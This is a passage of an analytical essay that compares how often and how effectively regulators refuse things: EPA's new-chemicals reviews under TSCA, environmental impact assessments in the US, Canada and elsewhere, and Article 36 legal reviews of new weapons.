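These counts don't show how hazardous the missing chemicals were. EPA still restricted 84% of the chemicals on which it made a determination in fiscal 2025, according to Prero, Culleen and colleagues in *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*. If companies had mainly dropped their worst chemicals, EPA should have had less reason to restrict the rest. Either companies can't predict what will worry EPA, or the agency's standards have risen as the applications improved. In the first case, the reform probably deterred good chemicals along with bad ones.

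### The same law, applied differently

EPA's decisions under the new law have also varied a great deal, as the next table shows for full notices and for exemptions from full review.

| Fiscal year | Full notices completed | Allowed without restrictions | Exemptions completed | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 485 | 16% | 555 | 19% |
| 2018 | 262 | 16% | 267 | 2% |
| 2019 | 402 | 66% | 309 | 0% |
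| 2020 | 319 | 55% | 241 | 1% |
| 2021 | 184 | 43% | 241 | 15% |
| 2022 | 147 | 23% | 304 | 39% |
| 2023 | 145 | 14% | 206 | 23% |
| 2024 | 216 | 19% | 190 | 8% |
| 2025 (to 1 August) | 126 | 20% | 214 | 10% |

EPA changed how it applied the standard for new chemicals in these years, although Congress did not change the standard itself. Around 2019, EPA often cleared a chemical for the company's intended use and relied on a separate new-use rule for other uses. It also tended to assume that workers would wear protective equipment. In March 2021, under a new administration, EPA announced that it would stop doing both. Some chemicals that count as unrestricted in 2019 would therefore have received a consent order in 2022, with much the same limits on their use.

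Most exemptions are for chemicals that a company makes at 10,000 kilograms a year or less, and that limit is binding. EPA is supposed to decide within 30 days. The exemption covers only the company that applied, so a competitor that wants to make the same chemical must file its own notice.

EPA denied 369 of the 2,610 exemption applications it had completed by August 2025, or 14%. This is far above the refusal rate for full notices, but a denied exemption is closer to a referral for a longer review, because the company can still submit a full notice for the same chemical. The denial may still stop a chemical that earns too little to justify the longer wait and higher fee.

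Denials rose from 2 in fiscal 2020 to 119 in 2022. EPA's table doesn't include the reasons. One likely reason is that in April 2021 the agency said it expected to deny most exemptions for PFAS, a large family of synthetic chemicals that break down extremely slowly, some of which harm people at very low doses. It had already granted about 600 of these exemptions. The tougher assumptions about worker protection probably contributed too, because the 30-day review leaves little time to negotiate over missing information.

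In December 2024, EPA issued a rule that made all PFAS ineligible for the main exemptions. The rule also requires companies to get EPA's approval before they start production under an exemption, a requirement Congress had set for full notices more than eight years earlier, in 2016. Prero and colleagues report that environmental and labour groups have challenged the rule in court, partly because they think some other long-lasting chemicals can still get through too easily.

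### Deciding without test data

After the reform, a lack of safety data no longer worked in a company's favor, but companies were not required to test their chemicals before applying. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office reported EPA's estimate that only about 15% of notices contained any health or safety test data.

Without test data, EPA's scientists compare the new chemical with known chemicals of similar structure. If a closely related chemical damages the liver, for example, they treat liver damage as a possible hazard. They then estimate how much of the new chemical workers and the public could be exposed to, often on pessimistic assumptions, and compare that amount with the dose that might cause harm. The method is fast and cheap, but it works badly when no closely related chemical has been well studied.

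Under the old law, missing data mostly helped the company, because EPA had to justify any demand for tests while the 90-day review period kept running. Now missing data is reason enough for EPA to restrict a chemical. This is closer to the burden of proof in drug law, although EPA usually allows the chemical with limits, whereas a drug company would have to run a trial.

GenX shows how such limits can fail. DuPont developed this PFAS to replace an older one, PFOA, which had contaminated drinking water and the blood of most Americans. In 2009, EPA let the company make GenX under a consent order that required it to capture 99% of what the process would otherwise release. But the order didn't cover another process at the same North Carolina plant, which had been releasing GenX as a by-product since about 1980. In 2017, people in Wilmington, downstream from the plant, learned from press reports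 that GenX was in their drinking water.

EPA's inspector general found in 2020 that EPA had checked compliance with the order by reading the company's own reports. EPA didn't inspect the plant for this purpose until June 2017, after the news had broken. GenX supports the criticism that reviewers attach conditions and then seldom check them, though it is not a simple case of a wrong clearance, because the clearance did not start the pollution.

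A review that relies so heavily on judgement is also vulnerable to pressure on the reviewers. In June 2021, four EPA scientists who assessed new chemicals complained through Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports government whistleblowers. They alleged that managers had pressed them to play down risks and had deleted hazards, including possible cancer, from their assessments. They thought managers cared too much about clearing the backlog of overdue reviews.

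In 2023, the inspector general reported that the programme lacked complete guidance for its reviews, which put the consistency and openness of its decisions at risk. In 2024, the inspector general found that managers had retaliated against three of the scientists for their scientific disagreements, for instance by giving them worse performance ratings. These findings make the complaint much more credible. They don't show how many assessments were wrong, or whether any dangerous chemical reached the market as a result.

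The scientists' complaint also points to a risk of the new default. When EPA could clear a chemical by doing nothing, managers had no need to change an assessment. Once every notice required a written finding, a scientist who wouldn't sign one could delay a product, which gave managers with a backlog a reason to pressure that scientist.

### Inhance

Nine of the 23 notices that EPA counts as not allowed came from one company, and a court cancelled EPA's decisions on those nine. The company, Inhance Technologies, treats plastic containers with fluorine gas so that fuel or pesticides don't seep through the walls. The process also creates PFAS, including PFOA. According to EPA, Inhance has treated up to 200 million containers a year.

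Inhance had used the process for about 40 years, so it was not a new product in the ordinary sense. EPA's authority came from a significant new use rule on long-chain PFAS, which it proposed in 2015 and finalized in 2020. EPA told Inhance in March 2022 that the rule applied to the process. Inhance kept using it, and submitted notices for the nine PFAS it was making only after the government sued that December.

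On 1 December 2023, EPA ordered Inhance to stop making three of the substances because of their danger to public health. The company also had to stop making the other six for as long as the process produced those three, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Orders Plastic Maker to Stop Production of PFAS by February* (2023). E&E News' *5th Circuit curbs EPA authority under chemical safety law* reports that this was the first time EPA had used this kind of authority. EPA issued two orders, but its table shows nine because it has an entry for each notice.

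Inhance told the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court that the orders would bankrupt it, and the court suspended them within two weeks, as Jenner & Block's *Earth Week 2024, Round Two* (2024) recounts. In March 2024, the Fifth Circuit (2024) cancelled the orders, holding that EPA could not treat a 40-year-old process as a "significant new use". EPA could still act under a different part of the law, which covers chemicals already in use and requires the agency to weigh costs against benefits, according to Goldberg Segalla's *Fifth Circuit Tells EPA 40-Year-Old Fluorination Process Isn’t New*.

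That route is much slower. In July 2024, EPA granted a petition from two environmental groups to start writing such a rule, the National Law Review reports. The groups also sued to force faster action, but a judge dismissed their case that December. An appeals court sided with EPA in May 2026 (Borst, 2026, *DC Circuit dismisses case for fast-tracked PFAS review*).

If we leave out the nine cancelled decisions, EPA has barred or held 14 chemicals under the new law, or 0.6% of completed notices. The Inhance case also shows how much a reviewer's power depends on acting before a product is in use. If Inhance had been proposing a new process in 2023, EPA could have kept it off the market just by withholding approval. Because the process was already running, stopping it threatened an existing business. The court suspended the orders almost at once, and EPA had to start again under a law that puts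 more of the burden of proof on the agency.

### Europe: "no data, no market"

Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a company must supply data to register a substance, a principle known as "no data, no market". It usually doesn't have to wait for anyone to evaluate the data, whereas a company in the United States can apply with almost no test data but must wait for a decision.

Data quality has been a persistent problem. ECHA examines only a sample of registrations in depth. In 2018, German authorities concluded that about a third of the registrations they had studied for high-volume chemicals failed to meet the legal requirements. Those chemicals were already on the market, and ECHA had to go through the files one at a time to request the missing studies.

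Authorisation is the part of REACH most like drug approval. It applies to substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer or build up in the body. Regulators first put a substance on a candidate list and may then move it to the authorisation list, which sets a date after which companies need permission to use it. An applicant must show that it controls the risk adequately or, if it can't, that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. ECHA's committees give an opinion, and the European Commission decides.

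The Commission has ruled on hundreds of uses and refused very few. Most permissions come with an expiry date and conditions such as monitoring workers' exposure. The low refusal rate also leaves out every company that stopped using a listed substance without applying. Nobody applied to use musk xylene, a fragrance ingredient, but perfume makers had already been abandoning it, so the listing may have done little to deter its use.

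Chromium trioxide, which is used in metal plating and causes lung cancer, is a more telling example because many companies wanted to keep using it. A group of suppliers applied in 2015 on behalf of a large number of customers. Use was due to end in September 2017, but companies could continue while the application was pending. The Commission approved most of the uses only in December 2020. In April 2023, the EU's Court of Justice annulled much of that approval because the Commission had granted it without enough information on the risks and the alternatives, but the court left it in force for up to a year to avoid a sudden stop.

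Delay therefore has opposite effects in the two systems, although both regulators are slow and refuse very little. An American company can't sell a new chemical until EPA finishes its review, so it loses sales for every month that EPA is late, while a European company that already uses a listed substance can keep using it until the Commission decides.

### Changes in 2026

EPA has not become more willing to clear new chemicals without conditions. In the first half of 2026, it found that only 13, including two microorganisms, were unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. It concluded that all the others it finished reviewing "may present" such a risk and so needed an order, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The queue, including exemptions, shrank from 584 cases in January to 571 in June.

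Environmental groups think EPA still approves too many new chemicals. In August, two of them sued over its approval of two such chemicals used to make semiconductors (Bergeson 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*).

Republicans in Congress want faster approvals. Marrapese and colleagues explain that a draft House bill would require EPA to show that an unreasonable risk is "more likely than not" before acting. Currently, EPA can restrict a chemical that "may" present such a risk, or that it knows too little about, so the change would move much of the burden of proof back to the agency. The draft would also prioritize chemicals that critical supply chains need, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026).

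A draft bill from Senate Republicans would let some companies start production under an enforceable plan for handling the chemical safely. It would also set consequences for EPA if the agency failed to act in time, and let accredited outside assessors do part of the review. Environmental groups called the draft "worse than we could have imagined" (Borst 2026, *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*).

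Neither draft has become law. With elections approaching, Congress put off changes to the act and extended only EPA's power to charge fees, until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Those fees pay for about a quarter of the new chemicals programme (Bergeson & Campbell, 2026, *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act*). After Democrats won both chambers in November, Aidala (2026) wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably leave the rest of the law alone. If the fees lapse, EPA will have less money but will still have to make a finding on every notice, and companies will have to wait.

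## Environmental impact assessment: whether a review without a veto changes what is built

EPA can keep a new chemical off the market, but the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) gives nobody a similar power over roads, dams or ski resorts. A review under the act can change what people build only indirectly, for example when officials learn something new from it or opponents use it in court.

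### From screening to decision

Screening comes first and determines whether a project needs a full assessment. In the EU, projects such as motorways, long-distance railways and nuclear plants always need one if they exceed a certain size. For smaller projects, such as housing or tourist developments, national authorities decide case by case or set their own thresholds. According to the European Commission's *Collection of information and data* (2024), these smaller projects made up about 82% of assessments in the countries with comparable figures.

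The United States screens federal actions by expected harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) reports that more than 100,000 federal actions a year fall under NEPA. If an agency isn't sure whether a project's effects would be significant enough to require a full environmental impact statement, it writes a shorter assessment. That assessment ends either in a "finding of no significant impact" or in a decision to prepare the full statement.

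The next step, scoping, sets which effects the study will cover, over how large an area and for how many years. The statement then describes the site, predicts what the project would do to it, and proposes mitigation, meaning measures that avoid, reduce or compensate for the harm. It also assesses whether the harm that remains is "significant". The public and other authorities comment, and officials decide on the project.

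Under NEPA, the assessment only informs the decision on whether to authorise a project. In Canada, Brazil, Chile and South Africa, the government uses the assessment to decide whether to authorise the project, so it can refuse on environmental grounds, though it can also accept the harm for the sake of the benefits.

### A ski resort and a railway

Two Supreme Court cases show how little NEPA requires of the final decision. The first, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, concerned a proposed ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. The Forest Service compared five levels of development, from none to a resort for 10,500 skiers at a time, and recommended the second largest, for 8,200.

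The valley below is winter range for the state's largest migratory deer herd. The Forest Service estimated that the herd might shrink by 15%, mainly because the resort would attract building on private land nearby. The state's game department thought the loss could exceed 50%.

An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service needed a complete mitigation plan before it could issue a permit for a ski resort. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), writing that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service had to discuss mitigation in enough detail for readers to judge the harm fairly, but it didn't have to adopt any of the measures. It could lawfully have decided that the skiing was worth the loss of the entire mule deer herd.

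The justices still wrote that the act's procedures were "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision", because officials would learn of problems before committing money. Publishing the statement would also warn local governments, which could use their own powers over building.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) was about an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses new railways, produced an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in December 2021, with conditions to reduce environmental harm. In 2023, an appeals court cancelled the approval because it found that the Board should have looked harder at the extra drilling in Utah and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

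The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, as the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) recounts. Five justices held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that courts must largely defer to agencies on what a statement should cover. The majority opinion, reproduced in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, describes NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". The other three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board could not lawfully have rejected the railway because of the oil it would carry, so a longer study of the oil's effects could not have changed the decision.

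### Canada: how 5% becomes a third

Unlike NEPA, Canada's federal system has refusals to count. Under a 2012 law, if an assessment found that a project was likely to cause significant harm, the federal cabinet had to decide whether that harm was "justified in the circumstances".

In *The Fate of Projects*, an analysis for the Canada West Foundation, a think tank, Orenstein (2018) counted what happened to projects on the federal register as of October 2018. Of the 86 projects that had left the process, 60 had completed their assessment, and the government approved 57 of those, or 95%. Developers ended another 21 assessments themselves. Orenstein's figures don't explain the remaining five projects, which may have been cancelled in some other way.

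| What counts as stopped | Number | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 3 | 60 completed assessments | 5% |
| Refusals and terminations by the developer | 24 | 81 projects with a stated outcome | 30% |
| Every project without an approval | 29 | 86 projects that left the process | 34% |
| Every project without an approval | 29 | 114, including 28 that the agency let through without a full assessment | 25% |

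None of these figures includes the 77 projects that were still under assessment. Some developers may have quietly given up on those too.

Review did not cause every termination. One developer dropped Aurora LNG, a gas export terminal, because the market had changed. A chromite mine in Ontario ran into logistical problems too large to solve. Orenstein links the decision to the regulatory process only for Energy East, a pipeline, and even there she also mentions a lack of political support. The share that review stopped therefore lies between 5% and 34%, and Orenstein's data don't allow a much narrower estimate.

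Her figures on significant harm are more informative. The assessments found such harm likely in 11 projects. The government approved eight of these (73%) and refused three, and it refused no project without such a finding. Whoever decides what counts as "significant" therefore has a great deal of influence.

The refusal rate looks higher in more recent decisions. Between August 2019 and March 2026, the government let 20 projects under the 2012 law go ahead and refused four, or 17%, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Key insights on Canada’s impact assessments*. With so few cases, the rise from 5% could be chance. A newer law took effect in 2019, so these were also older cases that had taken a long time to decide, and slow cases are often difficult.

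Under the newer law, the agency has ruled after an early planning phase that 25 projects needed a full assessment and 30 did not. Only three of the full assessments have finished, and all three projects received permission with conditions. The agency doesn't report how many developers withdrew. It also turned down 84 of the 91 requests for an assessment that it decided in those years, so a count of completed assessments leaves out most of the projects that screening lets through.

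In Canada, politicians still make the final federal decision. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a think tank, says that this makes approvals unpredictable and that a new process for projects "in the national interest" leaves this power in place.

### Refusals in other countries

In *Why are projects rarely rejected in environmental impact assessments?*, Fonseca and Gibson (2021) examined what leads to a refusal. They studied the rules that reviewers must follow and official review reports on 12 refused projects, five in Canada and seven in Brazil. They describe refusals as rare, based on online registries and anecdotal evidence, but don't calculate a rate.

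Reviewers in both countries gave similar reasons, in words rather than numerical limits: the severity of the damage to nature, the sensitivity of the location and the values of the local community. A developer would find it hard to predict a refusal from these criteria. Since all 12 projects were refused, the study can't show whether reviewers recommended approval for other projects that were just as harmful. Fonseca and Gibson also couldn't tell how much the reviewers' advice influenced the officials who made the decisions.

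*The contribution of EIA to decision making* set out to test the common complaint that environmental impact assessment in South Africa is a rubber stamp. A year of requests to provincial departments and consultants turned up only 17 refused projects, and some provinces had never refused one. The authorities kept a database of the projects they authorised but not of those they refused, so the 17 cannot be used to estimate a refusal rate.

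Officials objected to the choice of site, the loss of biodiversity or conflict with plans for the area, and only one refusal was purely procedural. Eight of the projects involved rezoning or developing vacant land, most often for housing.

Chile refused about 3% of energy projects, and Huneeus and colleagues found no clear link there between protest and approval. Authorities approved 93% of projects on the more demanding review track and 97% on the simpler one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

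The EU has no official refusal rate. Since 2017, member states have had to report how many assessments they carry out, for which kinds of project, and any data they have on duration and cost, but not refusals. Even the number of assessments is hard to compare. Greece reported an average of 1,317 a year and Germany 272, probably because they screen projects differently. Poland's figure fell from about 4,000 a year in 2005–2008 to about 1,100 in 2017–2022, although the European Commission warns that the two surveys used different methods.

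### A mine and a dam

Canada twice refused to let Taseko Mines build a copper and gold mine near Fish Lake in British Columbia, on land where the Tŝilhqot'in people have hunted and fished for generations. The province approved the plan, which would have destroyed the lake, but the federal government refused it in 2010 after a review panel found that the mine would do significant harm to fish and to the Tŝilhqot'in.

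Taseko then proposed a new design that kept the lake and moved the mine's waste further away, at an extra cost of about $300 million. A second panel concluded that polluted water would still seep into the lake, and the government refused again in 2014. Taseko lost its challenges in court, and the mine has not been built.

The first refusal shows that a reviewer with real power can get a developer to make an expensive change. It also worked much like a hold, since the company was free to return with a new design. The outcome lasted because the second panel tested whether that design would work, instead of treating the company's effort as sufficient.

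Officials in Chile had less success when they advised against the Ralco dam, a 570-megawatt hydroelectric project on indigenous land that would force hundreds of Pehuenche families to move. President Eduardo Frei bypassed them and approved the dam in 1998. In a count of decisions, Ralco would appear as an ordinary approval, although the reviewers had objected.

Chile's authorities approved HidroAysén, a complex of five dams in Patagonia, but the government revoked the permit after years of campaigning. As in the previous case, politics outweighed the assessment, but this time it worked against a dam project instead of for one.

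### Who writes the statement

Developers usually choose and pay the consultants who assess their projects. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *Politics are key* argues that this can lead consultants to understate social and environmental risks. A consultant who reports serious problems may find it harder to get the next contract. In Chile, companies finance most of the baseline studies, which describe the site before construction and so determine what later counts as damage.

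*Scientific Shortcomings in Environmental Impact Statements Internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2018) examined 68 recent statements from seven places, including British Columbia, California, Brazil and New Zealand. The number of possible impacts listed varied widely by place, but the number judged significant was low everywhere, with a median of two per project. For cumulative impacts, which a project causes in combination with others, the median was zero.

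Singh and colleagues think the methods of assessment are a likelier cause of these low counts than deterrence. They compared the areas that the statements covered with the published ranges of the animals discussed, and the number of years covered after a mine closes with how long acid drainage can last. The statements generally covered too small an area or too short a period.

Many of the statements also assumed, with little or no evidence, that mitigation would work. Some of the promises were too vague to enforce, such as measures "where feasible" or a "plan to create a plan to mitigate", which Singh and colleagues list. The final judgement concerns only the harm that remains after mitigation, so a consultant who assumes that replanting will replace a lost forest can report a significant impact as insignificant.

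In most cases, the consultants judged significance by professional opinion, and the statements didn't explain how they reached it. Under a system like Canada's, this opinion can determine whether the cabinet has to justify the project at all. Singh and colleagues did not visit the sites to see what damage the projects did, so they can't say how often the consultants were wrong. But the consultants' low counts of significant effects are hard to trust, because the experts were paid, their judgements were unexplained and the mitigation was untested.

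Laurance (2022) reports in *Why environmental impact assessments often fail* that a surprisingly large number of assessments contain major errors, and that the consequences are worst in developing countries rich in wildlife.

Better follow-up would reveal mistaken forecasts, but in the twentieth century hardly anyone checked whether developers had kept their promises. Canada now does some checking, and its agency carried out 364 inspections between August 2019 and March 2026. It also changed project conditions 35 times after new developments. These numbers don't show how often inspectors found violations or whether the original predictions were accurate.

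### What the review changes

Mitigation is the most visible result of assessment. Every project that Canada has cleared since 2019 after a full assessment came with conditions, as did the Utah railway. But a condition changes a project only if the developer would otherwise have done something else. The Forest Service's preference for 8,200 skiers over 10,500 doesn't establish that it made a concession to the deer, because it drew up the options itself and the smaller plan would look moderate beside any larger one.

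Screening gives developers a stronger reason to change their plans, even without a veto. An American agency can skip the full statement if it finds that mitigation will keep the harm below the "significant" level. A full statement takes a median of more than two years, so a developer can save time by moving a road away from a wetland or making a project smaller. The same incentive can encourage developers to split a large project into parts that each look harmless, which American courts have tried to prevent.

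Nobody seems to know how common such changes are. Legal Planet's *New State Survey Shows California Environmental Quality Act Rarely Impedes New Projects* reports that opponents sue over about 0.7% of the projects reviewed under California's own assessment law, which suggests that lawsuits rarely block projects there. However, the post notes that researchers have not yet properly studied how far developers choose sites and designs to avoid trouble. If developers often do this, lawsuits could be rare because the threat of them works. Cashmore (2004), reviewing research on the subject, concluded that assessment had so far offered more in theory than in practice.

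Events in the Methow Valley after 1989 suggest that a review without a veto can do a lot to stop a project. The resort's backers had won in the Supreme Court and hoped to open the ski area by 1992. Opponents brought further challenges to the Forest Service's studies, and the backers ran out of money, according to The Seattle Times' *No Peace In The Valley* (1999). A timber and property company bought the land at a foreclosure auction. It dropped the ski lifts and planned a resort about a quarter of the size.

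That plan failed too, for a different reason. The new owner needed water, but in October 1999 the state's Department of Ecology provisionally denied most of its water claims. The company gave up two months later. High Country News' *Land trust becomes green developer* reports that the company sold the site to a land trust, which offered a few large plots to buyers who agreed to build only one house on each. The state later acquired land there as winter range for the deer, according to the Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Early Winters Wildlife Area Unit*.

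The assessment was only partly responsible for the outcome. It gave opponents something to challenge, and the delays exhausted the first developer's money. But the backers had also been spending heavily on land, and a richer company might have survived the lawsuits. The second developer, by contrast, faced a regulator that could withhold something the developer needed.

The power to delay a project in this way depends on how closely judges read the statements. Judges who find that an agency broke the law usually cancel its decision, though they can instead send it back to the agency and leave the approval in force. Lower courts cancelled decisions often enough that the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* accuses them of turning NEPA into a tool for defeating infrastructure. It adds that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a challenge under the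 act.

Since the railway case, appeals courts have rejected several challenges to gas pipelines. One court wrote that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", or at least should be (American College of Environmental Lawyers, 2025). In January 2026, the government finalized its removal of the rules that had told all federal agencies how to carry out assessments (Council on Environmental Quality, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026). A critic quoted in Mills's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* says agencies now act as if NEPA were meaningless.

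These changes will help show why the act influenced projects. If agencies changed projects mostly because they learned from the studies, they should keep doing so, but if they mainly feared losing in court, their impact statements should become less thorough and the conditions they place on projects weaker. Developers that need a separate permit, as the Methow company did for water, would still have to satisfy a regulator that can refuse it.

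## Weapons reviews: whether an organisation refuses its own product

A defence ministry that wants a new weapon usually needs legal clearance only from its own lawyers, whereas the developer in the Methow Valley needed water from an agency that had no stake in the resort.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a State to determine whether it could lawfully use a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, such as targeting equipment or a plan to attack with swarms of drones. The State must check each one against the protocol and any other international law that binds it.

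The duty ends there. Dienelt (2018), in *The Shadowy Existence of the Weapons Review and Its Impact on Disarmament*, calls it an obligation of conduct and not of result, because Article 36 doesn't say what a State must do after a negative finding. Other rules forbid soldiers to use an unlawful weapon, but the article itself doesn't tell the ministry to cancel the order. Nor does it require an outside reviewer or the publication of any results. If one State finds a weapon unlawful, the finding doesn't bind any other State, as Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey (2002) point out in *New wars, new weapons?*

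Governments considered something stronger in the 1970s. According to Dienelt, one proposal would have created a committee of 31 States to recommend banning or limiting weapons that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately. Opponents argued that such ideas implied disarmament, which was outside the scope of the talks. The protocol does not include a committee of this kind.

Few States are known to meet even the minimum. Around 2005, only nine of the 166 parties were known to have a formal, full-time review programme. In 2016, when the protocol had 174 parties, a legal adviser at the ICRC said that 15 to 20 States were known to conduct their own reviews. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives a figure of fewer than 20, but takes it from a 2019 article. The increase since 2005 may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the later counts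 aren't limited to full-time programmes. The ICRC's examples also include the United States, which never joined the protocol and conducts reviews as a matter of policy.

Many other States rely on the manufacturer's information or on another country's review. Some may review weapons informally without disclosing it. The States known to conduct reviews include several large arms producers, so the share of new weapons that are reviewed is probably higher than the share of States that review them.

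### Nine national systems

The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) gives the fullest comparison. It describes nine review systems, based on governments' answers to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| State | Who reviews | Force of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Commission of six defence ministry members | Advice to the Chief of Defence, who usually follows it |
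| Germany | Steering group in the defence ministry | Binds unless overruled |
| Netherlands | Commission of senior defence officials | Advice to the minister, whose decision binds the armed forces |
| New Zealand | Director of Defence Legal Services | Binds, with no appeal |
| Norway | Committee under the Chief of Defence | Advice that the minister or Chief of Defence may set aside |
| Sweden | Independent delegation appointed by the government | Approval or non-approval, but without legal force |
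| Switzerland | Law of Armed Conflict Section in the defence ministry | The ministry cannot buy without a positive finding |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers in a defence ministry think tank | Formal written legal advice |
| United States | Lawyers in the department buying the weapon | The department cannot buy until the weapon meets the legal requirements |

A review's legal force is an imperfect guide to its influence. The finding of Germany's legal review is binding, but it settles the question by itself only in a small number of cases, such as when a treaty bans the weapon completely. Otherwise it gives officials criteria to weigh alongside political, military and financial considerations. The advice of Norway's committee has no legal force, but the committee carries significant weight in practice.

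Sweden comes closest to having an outside reviewer. Its weapons review delegation is not part of the government, and the armed forces and other agencies must report all their weapon projects to it. If a project fails review, the delegation encourages the agency to change the design or limit the weapon's use. But the agency can appeal to the government, and Daoust and colleagues note that the delegation cannot halt production.

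The American system is nearly the reverse. The lawyers work for the department buying the weapon, but the purchase cannot proceed without a satisfactory review. The lawyers can also delay the purchase if they have too little information. A programme manager who gets a negative review may ask for another based on new information. A lawyer acting alone usually cannot attach conditions to a weapon's use.

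### The Dutch record

The Netherlands has the most informative record. A working group investigates each weapon and drafts an opinion for a commission, which advises the minister. The Chief of Defence chairs the commission, and its members include the head of the organisation that manages equipment purchases and the director of legal affairs. Because the commission decides by consensus, members who want a weapon can block a recommendation to refuse it, and the director of legal affairs can block a recommendation to approve it.

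The commission can recommend approval, approval with conditions, or rejection. By 2017, it had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions, and Boulanin and Verbruggen report that all its other opinions included "some conditions or restrictions". Taken literally, this suggests that the commission had never rejected a weapon outright, though Boulanin and Verbruggen don't explicitly say so.

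One reason is that reviewers warn a service early if its request is likely to be refused. The service can then withdraw the request or propose a different weapon. Suppose the armed forces request 50 weapons and the reviewers object to ten of them. The forces withdraw six requests and replace the other four weapons with models that pass. The commission then approves 44 weapons and refuses none, although the review has stopped a fifth of the weapons originally requested.

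The Dutch conditions bind the armed forces through operating instructions or orders from the Chief of Defence. A condition can rule out a use that some commanders might want, as in Buchan's example of an autonomous incendiary weapon that soldiers may use against buildings and vehicles but not against people. A condition that repeats the existing law on protecting civilians would change much less. The compendium doesn't describe the Dutch conditions in enough detail to show which kind is more common.

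A Dutch clearance is not always final. Some opinions require another review after a set period, and in 2015 the commission extensively changed an earlier opinion after reviewing it again.

### Why nobody can calculate a refusal rate

The compendium does not name any refused weapons or give the number of refusals for any of the nine countries. Belgium and the Netherlands restrict access to their records to officials who need them. The United States seems to have become more secretive. Daoust and colleagues reported in 2002 that most American reviews were unclassified and open to requests from the public, but by 2017 the Pentagon was describing its records as classified.

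Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published review may reveal a weapon's weaknesses to an enemy. But a government could publish the number of refusals without naming the weapons. Even the ICRC asks States to share their procedures, but not necessarily the outcomes.

Sweden would be the easiest place to start counting refusals, because it keeps a public register of the delegation's documents and anyone can ask for those that aren't secret. But the delegation carried out only two or three reviews a year at the time of SIPRI's survey. Even if it refused nothing in 25 reviews, about a decade's work, the true refusal rate could plausibly be as high as 11%.

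It is also unclear what to count as a review. British lawyers normally review a weapon at three stages of its purchase, so a single missile could count as one review or three. If the ministry drops the missile after an objection at the first stage, the records may show a cancelled project and no refusal. The lawyers also write "non-reviews" for equipment that doesn't need a review, such as an ordinary radio, and counting these would lower the refusal rate.

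Even with complete records, the refusal rate would probably be low because few weapons are unlawful in all circumstances. American reviewers ask whether a weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether the law bans its whole class. An ordinary rifle passes, even though a soldier could use it to murder prisoners. Officials also know about the main treaty bans, so a ministry that respects them is unlikely to request a chemical weapon. Swiss lawyers get involved when officials draft the specifications, before anyone chooses a model.

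Governments have stopped some weapons for humanitarian reasons, but not always because of a review. In 1988, a US Army legal review concluded that using lasers against people was lawful, even if they blinded soldiers. In 1995, governments agreed on a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon adopted a similar policy, and the Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that critics feared would blind people. It took a public campaign and the protocol to stop a type of weapon that the Army's lawyers had cleared.

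A ministry can also abandon limits it set for itself. In 2008, the Pentagon decided that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. It abandoned that deadline in November 2017 because it didn't have enough safer replacements. This suggests that a voluntary limit is weakest when it is about to deprive the organisation of a weapon it already relies on. It doesn't show that the Pentagon would ignore a legal ban, because the policy went further than the law required.

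### Lawyers inside the buying ministry

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews*, British lawyers review a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing a capability ("Initial Gate"), when it commits to buying a particular weapon ("Main Gate"), and when the finished weapon enters service. One lawyer follows the project and drafts the review. The procurement team checks that the draft describes the technology correctly, and a second lawyer must also sign the review.

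Early review gives the lawyers more influence. Suppose a missile costs £10 million to study, £100 million to develop and £400 million to buy. If the lawyers object at Initial Gate, at most £10 million is wasted. If they object just before the missile enters service, £510 million is wasted and the forces lose a weapon they were expecting. Lawyers who raise problems early therefore face much less pressure to find the weapon lawful. The British system at least avoids a problem that Ortolano and Shepherd found in environmental assessment, where the review often began after the important decisions had been made.

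A defence ministry also has a selfish reason to listen to a weapons review. If it buys an unlawful weapon, it has paid for something its soldiers cannot lawfully use and allies may refuse to operate alongside. Germany builds this into its test by requiring a new weapon to have a sufficiently broad range of realistic lawful uses. A drug company, by contrast, can earn a lot from a bad drug that gets approved.

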